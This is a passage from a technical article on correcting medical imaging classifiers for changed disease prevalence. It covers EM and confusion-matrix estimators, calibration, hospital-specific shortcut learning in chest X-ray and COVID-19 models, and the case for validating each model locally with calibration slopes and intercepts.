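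If the model never ranks a rare class first, the confusion matrix has a row of zeros and cannot be inverted. One remedy is to average the model's probabilities for each class instead of counting its top choices, because a class that never comes first can still get a higher probability when it is the true one. Another is to merge classes. Their shares can then no longer be estimated separately, but the estimates for the remaining classes can still be accurate.

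### Detecting a shift from the outputs

Under the same three assumptions, the base rates have changed if and only if the shares of the predicted classes have changed. A hospital can therefore look for a shift with an ordinary statistical test that compares the model's outputs on old and new cases. This is much easier than comparing the images, because each image consists of thousands of numbers and each output of only a few.

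Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They divided 60,000 images equally into training, validation and test sets, and removed a fraction of the fives from the first two. After training a small network, they compared its outputs on the validation and test sets using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When they removed no fives, the test's false alarm rate matched the level they had set. When they removed half, it detected the shift more often than a leading test that compared the images directly, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels. Training the network for longer improved detection.

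The model is fixed, so a real change in its outputs must come from a change in the inputs. The cause could be a new scanner as easily as a new base rate, and only the assumption of label shift rules out the scanner. A negative result does not show that the images are the same, because the test misses any change in them that leaves the distribution of the outputs unchanged.

The test is useful even to someone who accepts label shift. If the base rates have not changed, the estimated ratios will still differ from 1 because of sampling error, and using those ratios to correct the model can make it worse. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the model only after the test has found a shift. They do this by retraining it with each case weighted by the ratio for its class.

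### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues, who derived the replacement formula, also found a way to use it when the new base rate is unknown. Their procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between estimating missing data, here the diagnoses, and estimating the quantity of interest from them. It has four steps:

1. Take the training base rate as the first estimate.
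2. Correct every patient's probabilities to the current estimate with the replacement formula.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all patients. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

A model trained at a base rate of 50% might give four new patients probabilities of illness of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. These need no correction at the training base rate, so the first estimate of the new base rate is their average, 0.65. But the probabilities were calculated for a population in which half of patients are ill, so their average is too close to 50% if the new base rate is higher. Correcting them to a base rate of 65% raises each one, and their new average, 0.75, is the next estimate.

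| | Original output | Corrected to 65% | Corrected to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Patient 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Patient 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Patient 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

In this example, the estimate keeps rising towards 100%. The arithmetic is right, but four patients are far too few to estimate the base rate reliably. EM finds the base rate that makes the observed images most probable, and these four images are only about twice as probable if every patient is ill as if half are. EM returns the better-fitting rate without indicating how weakly the sample favours it.

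In symbols, EM maximises

Σ_n log Σ_k w_k P_old(k | x_n)

over the possible base rates, where n runs over the unlabelled patients. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this function is concave, since it adds up logarithms of linear functions. It therefore has no lesser peaks at which the procedure could get stuck. Each round uses only the model's outputs, so its cost does not depend on the size of the images.

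EM and black box shift estimation both require a model whose output depends on the case. If a model gives every patient the training base rate, the average output equals EM's starting value and EM stops at once. Someone who saw only the result would conclude that the prevalence had not changed, although the outputs contain no information about the new prevalence. Black box shift estimation fails visibly with such a model, because the confusion matrix has no inverse.

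### Why EM needs calibrated outputs

In their original paper, Saerens and colleagues found that EM estimated base rates better than the standard procedure, which used a confusion matrix. This result may not hold for modern neural networks, because EM treats their outputs as true probabilities and those outputs are often badly calibrated. The confusion matrix instead records how the model behaves on labelled cases.

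In the two-hospital example, the scan result occurs in 40% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. With the earlier network that starts from equal classes and doubles every log-odds, EM would estimate prevalence at 8% in the hospital where 2% of patients are ill, however many patients the hospital had. The two-class formula would still give 2%, because doubling the log-odds does not change which patients have an output above 50%.

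Outputs can be biased as well as overconfident. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling often left the average output for a class above or below that class's true share. This bias can show up in EM's estimate as a change in the base rate. They got better results by adding a bias term for each class, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. It gives the same form of correction as the affine scaling of Godau and colleagues.

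The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. In the original retinal data, 73% of the images were healthy, and resampling changed this to 90% or 50%. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated ratios, multiplied by 1,000. The confusion-matrix method in the table is the version that averages probabilities.

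| | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe shift: EM | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, severe shift: confusion matrix | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Retina, 90% healthy: EM | 57 | 53 | 10 |
| Retina, 90% healthy: confusion matrix | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| Retina, 50% healthy: EM | 197 | 209 | 195 |
| Retina, 50% healthy: confusion matrix | 434 | 384 | 464 |

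On CIFAR-10, EM's error was nearly nine times that of the confusion matrix method without calibration, and about a fifth of it with calibration. The retinal results are less uniform. When the healthy share fell to 50%, EM had the lower error even without calibration, and calibration barely changed its estimates. Calibration still improved the corrected classifications, raising the gain in accuracy from 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

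Alexandari and colleagues also found that the choice of old base rate can cause errors. It can be estimated by counting the labels in the old data or by averaging the model's outputs on that data. The two agree for a calibrated model. If they disagree, EM with the label counts will estimate a shift even when the new patients come from the same population, and they prove that only the average output avoids this. On the retinal images, EM with temperature scaling and label counts reduced accuracy by 65 percentage points at 50% healthy and by 92 points at 90% healthy, while using the average output raised it by two to three points. After calibration with class bias terms, the choice made no difference. The average output is also the only option when the training labels can't be counted, as with a language model.

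Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain these results mathematically in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They prove that if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible, EM's estimate converges to the true base rates as the number of unlabelled cases grows. With more than two classes, they require the model to be calibrated on the full set of probabilities, not just on each class separately. For example, among all the patients given 20% normal, 50% pneumonia and 30% tuberculosis, the three classes must occur in those proportions.

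The model need not be accurate if it is calibrated, but miscalibration can bias the estimate however large the sample. In an example from the same paper, a single measurement follows a different bell curve for each of two classes. The model outputs only which side of the midpoint the measurement falls on, always with the same confidence. EM's error is then proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift from 50%. If the model is right 84% of the time on balanced data but its confidence is always 95%, EM will estimate a prevalence of about 20% when the true prevalence is 10%.

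For the general case, Garg and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two terms. The first comes from the limited number of unlabelled cases and shrinks with the square root of that number. The second is proportional to the calibration error, which only more labelled cases or a better calibration method can reduce. Both terms grow when the outputs separate the classes poorly.

Garg and colleagues also show that EM can do better than the confusion matrix because of the detail in the probabilities, not because of the maximum likelihood method. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, because it replaces each output with the true class frequencies among all cases that have the same predicted class. A scan with a 51% probability of pneumonia then counts the same as one with 99%. To test whether this loss of detail mattered, they ran the maximum likelihood method on outputs calibrated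 in this crude way, and it did about as well as black box shift estimation. With finer calibration, the squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work changes how the estimate uses the probabilities. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add a Dirichlet distribution to EM. This is a probability distribution over possible sets of class shares, with one parameter α_k for each class. In the averaging step, it works like adding α_k − 1 imaginary patients of class k:

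new estimate for class k = (α_k − 1 + sum of corrected probabilities for k) / (total over all classes)

An earlier method used the same α for every class, which pulls the estimate towards equal shares. Hu and Barria give each class its own parameter and update it in every round, in proportion to the current estimate. The imaginary patients therefore match the current estimate and add no outside knowledge about the hospital. Hu and Barria choose a constant that sets the number of imaginary patients, but it cancels out of the equations once the estimate stops changing. The constant does affect how quickly the estimate moves, so part of the improvement over plain EM may come from stopping early.

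They tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the training data some classes were much rarer than others. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated class shares, which is zero for a perfect estimate. These are the ImageNet results when the largest class in the test data was 50 times the size of the smallest:

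| | Divergence | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain EM | 1.584 | 46.0% |
| Confusion matrix | 0.351 | 50.9% |
| EM with the same α for every class | 0.229 | 51.2% |
| EM with a separate α for each class | 0.180 | 52.8% |
| The same, one case at a time | 0.224 | 52.2% |

Plain EM has by far the largest error, but Hu and Barria do not describe calibrating the networks first. The comparison therefore probably shows how EM performs without a step it needs, and may not contradict the results from 2020. Better estimates do not always improve the classifications. In one CIFAR-100 test, the new method reduced the divergence from 0.109 with plain EM to 0.053, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 68.3% instead of 68.5%.

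The version in the last row updates the estimate after each case, which suits a hospital where patients arrive one by one. The estimate took about 1,500 to 2,000 cases to stabilise on CIFAR-100 and at least 10,000 on ImageNet. A larger constant makes the estimate more accurate but slower to respond to a change in prevalence.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. The method first takes the class shares among the model's most confident predictions as a provisional base rate. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident. For each case, it corrects the probabilities to the current base rate, adds the most probable class to the count and updates the base rate. Finally, it corrects all the cases once more and counts again. Only the top class has to be right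 after each correction, so the method depends less than EM on the exact probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 simulated shifts for each setting on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. After calibration with class bias terms, their method had the lowest error. In a severe shift on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labelled cases for calibration, its squared error multiplied by 1,000 was 2.1, compared with 3.2 for EM and 4.7 for a refined confusion-matrix method. Without calibration, the errors were 12.6, 14.1 and 5.3 respectively. The method's weaker theoretical requirement did not remove the need for calibration in practice. According to the abstract, the method consistently beats EM under different calibrations, but EM had the lower error in every MNIST setting with temperature scaling.

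The method also assumes that the model is accurate and is confident about most cases, which is reasonable for handwritten digits but often wrong in diagnosis. At the hospital where 2% of patients are ill, even a scan with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability of disease only to 14%. "Healthy" is the most probable class for every patient, so the final count would put the prevalence at 0%. EM would find the correct 2%, given the same calibrated outputs and enough patients.

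When Zhang and colleagues used the estimates to correct the model's predictions under severe shifts, accuracy rose slightly but average recall (sensitivity averaged over the classes) fell markedly. They conclude that current methods for adapting a classifier to new base rates are unreliable. But they always chose the most probable class, which treats all errors as equally serious, so the fall in recall is not evidence against combining a correction with a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is.

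Neither team used medical data, and both created every shift by resampling standard image sets, so the cases within each class stayed the same. Alexandari and colleagues used retinal images, which are closer to practice, but these also came from a single dataset with an artificial shift. These experiments compare the estimators under label shift, but they do not show how large the errors become when a real hospital also has different scanners or sicker patients.

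## The view that models learn where disease is common

The estimators above all look for a single new base rate, but a model trained on patients from several hospitals may have learned several. If it can recognise the hospital, scanner or ward from the image, and disease is more common in some of these places than in others, it can start each patient from the base rate of the place. A calibrated model of this kind has the output

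log-odds of disease = log prior odds at the patient's hospital + log likelihood ratio of the findings

The replacement formula adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, so it doesn't change the difference between hospitals.

That difference was very large in the chest X-rays that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% did. The prior odds differ by a factor of about 43, so a model that recognises the hospital would give a Mount Sinai patient about 43 times the odds of pneumonia that it gives an NIH patient with the same findings.

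Suppose this model moves to a third hospital, where 1% of patients have pneumonia. The combined prevalence in the two training hospitals was 10.3%, so someone adjusts the model's outputs from a base rate of 10.3% to 1%. A patient with uninformative findings should now get a probability of 1%. Instead, the adjusted output is 4.4% if the new hospital's images resemble those from Mount Sinai, and 0.1% if they resemble those from NIH.

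If every image at the new hospital carries the same cue, the remaining error is still a constant and could be estimated from confirmed diagnoses. But if the model can distinguish several scanners or wards within the hospital, the error differs between them, and the model also ranks patients in the wrong order.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana, where 1.0% showed pneumonia. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. For NIH and Mount Sinai, they tested the networks on patients who were not in the training data. They used the Indiana images only for testing. These are the AUCs:

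| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on that hospital's patients, so the extra data hardly improved the network's ability to tell ill from healthy patients at the same hospital.

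Another network, trained to name the hospital an image came from, correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark the left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and in NIH images an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

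A model trained on data from only one hospital can still learn where disease is common. A network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### What the hospital alone can achieve

Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. This group-only baseline is easy to check approximately, by applying each hospital's prevalence to its number of test images:

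| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai (8,388 images) | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH (22,062 images) | 265 | 21,797 |

The AUC is calculated from pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In 73.0% of these pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 1.7%, the hospitals are reversed and the rule ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 25.2%, both images come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half, which gives an AUC of 0.857. This is slightly below 0.861, probably because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the full data. The published accuracy figures imply a prevalence of about 36%, which gives 0.861.

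The same pairs explain the network's AUC of 0.931. Given its AUCs within each hospital, the network trained on both must have ranked about 98% of the pairs from different hospitals correctly, as the rule did. Its advantage over the rule therefore came entirely from the quarter of pairs in which both patients were at the same hospital.

This doesn't prove that the network had learned two base rates. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images also had a higher AUC on the pooled set (0.862) than at either hospital, even though it had no NIH images from which to learn a second base rate. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker, since most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

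### Varying only the prevalence gap

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every set and the same in men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The "hospital alone" column shows the result of the pair calculation for each set's prevalences.

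| NIH prevalence | Mount Sinai prevalence | Hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the closest the study comes to a causal test. The pooled AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the networks must have learned which one that was in their own training set. If Mount Sinai's patients had merely looked sicker, moving most of the pneumonia cases to NIH would have lowered the AUC. The increase was larger when Mount Sinai had the extra cases, which suggests that its patients also looked sicker.

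When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled set. Its AUC in Indiana fell as the gap in prevalence grew, but this may be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the lowest value (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for equal prevalence (0.645 to 0.819). Another possible cause is that the training cases came from a less varied group of patients, since 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the most extreme sets came from one hospital.

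### The 39 cases, the labels and the calibration slopes

The intervals are wide because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the AUC of 0.815 there was still clearly below the pooled AUC of 0.931. However, it was higher than the network's AUC within either training hospital, so the gap does not mean that the network performed worse in Indiana than at those hospitals. The pooled AUC did not describe performance at any one hospital, and the data from the training hospitals are enough to show this.

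The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, an algorithm trained on 405 hand-labelled reports counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal standard than at the other two. Part of the 34.2% may reflect this difference. If so, the network learned where the label was common as well as where the disease was. Different labels could also explain why networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. They can't explain the results of the experiment with the five sets, because each hospital's labelling method was the same in every set.

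Zech and colleagues report calibration slopes from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai network at NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. They do not state in the text whether the regression used probabilities or log-odds. On the probability scale, an outdated base rate can produce such slopes by itself. Changing the base rate from 34.2% to 1.2% turns predictions of 25% and 35% into 0.77% and 1.24%, which gives a slope of 0.047. The opposite change turns 2% and 3% into 47% and 57%, which gives a slope of about 10. The reported slopes would be evidence of a further fault only if the regression used log-odds, because a change in the base rate leaves the slope at 1 on that scale.

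### Hip fractures and COVID-19

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) extended the within-hospital comparison to many variables. They used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A model that used the image had an AUC of 0.78, while one that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, had an AUC of 0.89.

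They then paired the 207 fracture images in the test set with images without fractures, matching the patients more closely in each round. A model cannot use the matched variables to tell which patient in a pair has a fracture.

| How they chose the patients without fractures | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
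| Also similar hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the patient and hospital variables were the main source of its predictions. But the model was weak. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, the first ten principal components of a standard network's features. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the model had little other information to use.

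Badgeley and colleagues used the same test to reanalyse a stronger model, an Australian hip fracture detector developed by Gale and others, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. The detector first located the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution, and it had about twice as many training images. The test was less strict this time because there were fewer variables to match on, but the result still suggests that a model does not have to rely on such cues when the disease is clearly visible to it.

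The opposite extreme occurred early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. A rule that uses only the source then has an AUC of 1, and the AUC within a source is undefined because each source contains only one class. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on two datasets of this kind. The first network's AUC fell from 0.995 on new images from its own sources to 0.70 on the other dataset. The second dataset came from a single region of Spain, but the second network's AUC still fell, from 0.992 to 0.76.

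To test whether different definitions of a positive case could explain the fall, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained. They also swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This example involves only two images, but it shows that a marker with no medical meaning can change the output.

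### Do newer imaging models still do this?

Newer networks can still recognise where an image came from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classifier distinguished four public collections of chest X-rays almost perfectly. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had used the same four collections and found that the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image were enough to identify its collection 73% of the time, against 25% by chance. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site can be read from brain MRI networks before any pretraining, so a network does not need to be trained on disease to carry this information.

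A model can recognise the site without using it to predict disease, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) compared 13 sets of image features and found no significant relation between how clearly the features revealed the scanner and how well they worked on a new one. Evidence that a model uses such information has to come from its predictions of disease. Kina and Petersen found such evidence in classifiers built on two large pretrained image models, whose internal features they left unchanged. These classifiers did better overall than the standard network described earlier, but they also relied on chest drains. One classifier's outputs were too high for patients with a drain and too low for those without.

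Calculating the AUC within each site is a good way to detect reliance on the site, but it misses cues that vary within a site. In the liver data of Pritha and colleagues, 38%, 61% and 52% of the patients on three scanners had cirrhosis. A software error had blanked out the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations. On the first two scanners, 74 of the 93 patients with blank images had cirrhosis, while on the third, none of the 22 did. A model trained on the first two scanners could learn that a blank image meant cirrhosis, and its AUC on the third was 0.171. When the training data also included patients from the third scanner, the AUC among that scanner's patients was 0.726, so the fault was apparent only when the whole scanner was left out. After the error was corrected, the AUC on the third scanner was 0.519 when it was left out of training and 0.568 when it was included.

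The choice of test also affected how the models compared. Pritha and colleagues measured how well each model ranked patients by disease stage, comparing only patients from the same scanner, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With all the scanners in training, a neural network scored 0.750 and a model based on hand-designed features scored 0.723, a difference that was not statistically significant. On scanners left out of training, they scored 0.646 and 0.561 respectively.

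When disease prevalence is equal at every site in the training data, the site by itself no longer predicts disease, but equalising prevalence can also lower accuracy. Compton and colleagues divided patients into four groups by hospital and disease status and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding a second hospital's data to the training set lowered this figure, even though the test included patients from that hospital. Equalising prevalence improved the result in 45 of the 47, but in 12 of these 45, training on one hospital alone was still at least as good. Equalising also lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it meant discarding images.

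In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose disease status could be predicted correctly from their hospital and fell for the others. Compton and colleagues treat this as evidence of a shortcut, but a model that applied each hospital's correct base rate would show the same pattern. At a fixed threshold, a higher base rate leads the model to correctly identify more of the ill patients and fewer of the healthy ones.

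### What an outside site can and cannot show

A fall in performance at a new site can have causes other than learned base rates. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses breast screening data from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, where 1.3% of examinations were suspicious. Adding abnormal cases from two outside collections to the training data reduced the AUC on local patients from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. A classifier could also tell the collections apart almost perfectly, so the model may have learned to treat images that looked like those from the outside collections as abnormal.

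Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. They tested the models on mixed sets in which every outside image was abnormal. A model that flagged images because they looked like they came from outside should have done extremely well on these sets, but the improvements were modest, and no model did better than the original, which was trained only on local data. The outside collections consist largely of obvious cancers, some on digitised film, and may have taught the model little about the subtle abnormalities that screening has to find.

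Disease prevalence played no part in one study of brain scans. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) trained classifiers to identify the type of MRI scan from features that eight models extracted from images in 17 datasets. The features worked within every dataset, but most failed on a dataset left out of training. Removing the information about the dataset did not help. They found that the features that distinguished scan types differed between datasets, so a rule learned on some datasets did not work on another.

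A good result at a new site isn't conclusive either, because shortcuts can work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the original hospitals and new ones. If either feature is related to COVID-19 in both settings, a model can use it without any fall in AUC.

### When the hospital is legitimate evidence

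A defender of these models can reply that Bayes' rule requires a base rate, and that the hospital is a good guide to it. If the labels are right, a third of the Mount Sinai images did show pneumonia. A model that serves only the two training hospitals is better calibrated if it takes this into account, and the higher pooled AUC is a real improvement for anyone ranking patients from both. This argument holds as long as the relation between hospital and disease lasts. Moving a scanner from an intensive care unit to an outpatient clinic can end that relation without changing the images' technical features.

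Even a lasting relation can mislead a doctor who doesn't know that the model has used it. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on an inpatient ward as in the emergency department. If the model already includes this factor and the doctor adjusts for the ward again, the odds are multiplied by about 2 instead of 1.4. Badgeley and colleagues consider using such information beneficial in a system that decides alone, but undesirable in one whose score a radiologist combines with the patient's history. They simulated the second case by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

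Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, tested whether chest X-ray models depend on what a doctor could already know. They used notes from earlier hospital stays to estimate each patient's probability of disease before the X-ray. They then paired patients with and without the disease who had nearly the same estimate, and the models did substantially worse on these pairs. Performance fell less when they reweighted the full test set so that the estimate no longer predicted the disease. The models may have been inferring the patient's history from the image. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk patients with and without the disease may be harder to tell apart, and matching increases the share of high-risk patients among those without it.

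Developers can keep the benefit of local base rates without building them into the model. The group-wise version of the replacement formula that Kina and Petersen use divides each patient's predicted odds by the training prior odds of that patient's group, then multiplies by prior odds common to all groups. For the two hospitals in the pneumonia study, this would remove the factor of 43, and each hospital could then apply its own current base rate. The method does not extend directly to a third hospital, because its patients have no training base rate and nobody knows in advance which learned base rate the model will apply to them.

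## The view that only local outcomes can settle it

The third hospital can find out which base rate a model applies by comparing its outputs with the patients' confirmed diagnoses. People who hold the third view want every hospital to do this for every model. The replacement formula and the estimates from unlabelled cases both assume label shift, and nobody can check that assumption directly without knowing which patients are ill.

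### The case for testing at every site

Developers usually test a model on data from one or a few outside hospitals before they release it. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that this provides little evidence of how the model will perform at the next hospital, partly because researchers often choose the outside data for convenience. Results from a similar hospital don't solve the problem, because no validated measure of similarity exists and two hospitals with the same mix of patients may have different equipment and procedures.

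Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. A change in base rate alone can't cause such a fall. They also cite Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, who tested mortality models across 179 American hospitals and found that differences between hospitals significantly affected performance.

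Youssef and colleagues propose "recurring local validation". Before using a model, a hospital tests it on the hospital's past records or runs it in silent mode, recording the outputs and comparing them with later diagnoses. The hospital then adjusts the model to the local data and repeats the test at regular intervals.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They write that good results at tens of hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee a good result at the next one.

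One of their examples is a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. For a new hospital, the 95% prediction interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89. Without local outcomes, a hospital could not have known whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or only about half as many. The calibration slope was more predictable. Its interval ran from 0.34 to 0.66, so a new hospital could expect the predictions to be too extreme.

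### What the calibration slope and intercept reveal

The main diagnostic is the logistic regression of local outcomes on the model's log-odds. Call the model's log-odds for a patient s. If the model was calibrated on the training population, s was the true log-odds of disease among the patients who received that output. By Bayes' rule,

s = log [p(s | ill) / p(s | healthy)] + log prior odds_old

Label shift leaves the distribution of the outputs within each class unchanged, so the first term is the same at the new hospital and only the prior odds differ:

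true log-odds = s + log (prior odds_new / prior odds_old)

The regression estimates the numbers a and b in

true log-odds = a + b × s

With enough patients, the slope b is therefore 1 and the intercept a is the log ratio of the prior odds, which for the two hospitals is log(0.0204 / 0.4286), or −3.04. The two groups of patients in that example show the same result:

| | Patients with the scan result | Everyone else |
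|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 77% | 21% |
| Model's log-odds | 1.23 | −1.31 |
| Share who are ill at the second hospital | 14% | 1.3% |
| Log-odds of that share | −1.81 | −4.35 |
| Difference from the model's log-odds | −3.04 | −3.04 |

The model's log-odds for the two groups are 2.54 apart, and so are the true ones, which is why the slope is 1.

A slope of 0.5 would mean that the model moves the log-odds twice as far as the findings justify. A new base rate can't correct this, but Platt scaling can, because it replaces s with a + b × s, where a and b come from the regression. Slopes can also be too high. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports slopes of 2.78 to 3.53 for models that predict death in intensive care. These models gave probabilities that were too close together.

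Some models have a calibration slope other than 1 even on new patients from their home hospital. Under label shift, such a model keeps its slope and only its intercept changes. Evaluators therefore need to know the home slope before attributing a poor slope at a new hospital to the move.

The intercept has two common definitions. The joint intercept is estimated together with the slope. "Calibration-in-the-large" usually means the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. For a calibrated model under label shift, both equal the constant from Bayes' rule, but they can differ widely when the slope is wrong. For deaths within a year, *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* reports a slope of 0.287, a joint intercept of 0.228 and a calibration-in-the-large of 1.398. Anyone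 who compared the joint intercept with the expected constant would have thought the model was nearly right on average, although 79% more patients died than it predicted.

The reverse can also happen. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care. Its developers recalibrated it on patients from the original hospital. On patients from outside that hospital, its calibration-in-the-large was −0.08 and its calibration slope was 0.72, so the average risk was about right but the individual predictions were too extreme.

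### Why a slope of 1 does not prove label shift

If a model was calibrated in its original setting and the local diagnoses are reliable, a slope clearly different from 1 rules out pure label shift. Other changes can also leave the slope at 1, so a slope of 1 does not confirm pure label shift.

Suppose a new scanner raises the model's log-odds by 1 for every patient. The slope stays at 1, but the intercept for a change in prevalence from 30% to 2% becomes −4.04 instead of −3.04. A hospital that knows its prevalence can notice the mismatch.

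Covariate shift can also lower prevalence, for instance when a hospital admits fewer elderly patients. If the model already gives the right probability for each patient, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. The replacement formula would add a constant to outputs that need no correction.

A third possibility is a hospital that sees mostly unclear cases. Suppose the log-odds of ill and healthy patients at the old hospital follow two bell curves with means 4 apart and a variance of 4 each. At the new hospital, the means are 1 apart, each variance is 1, and the midpoint is the same. The slope is 1 at both hospitals, and the intercept reflects only the prevalence. But the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, which rules out label shift.

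Evaluators should therefore also check whether the intercept matches the known change in prevalence, and whether the AUC, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Even if the model passes these checks, errors in different patient groups can cancel out.

### A thyroid cancer model with almost no change in prevalence

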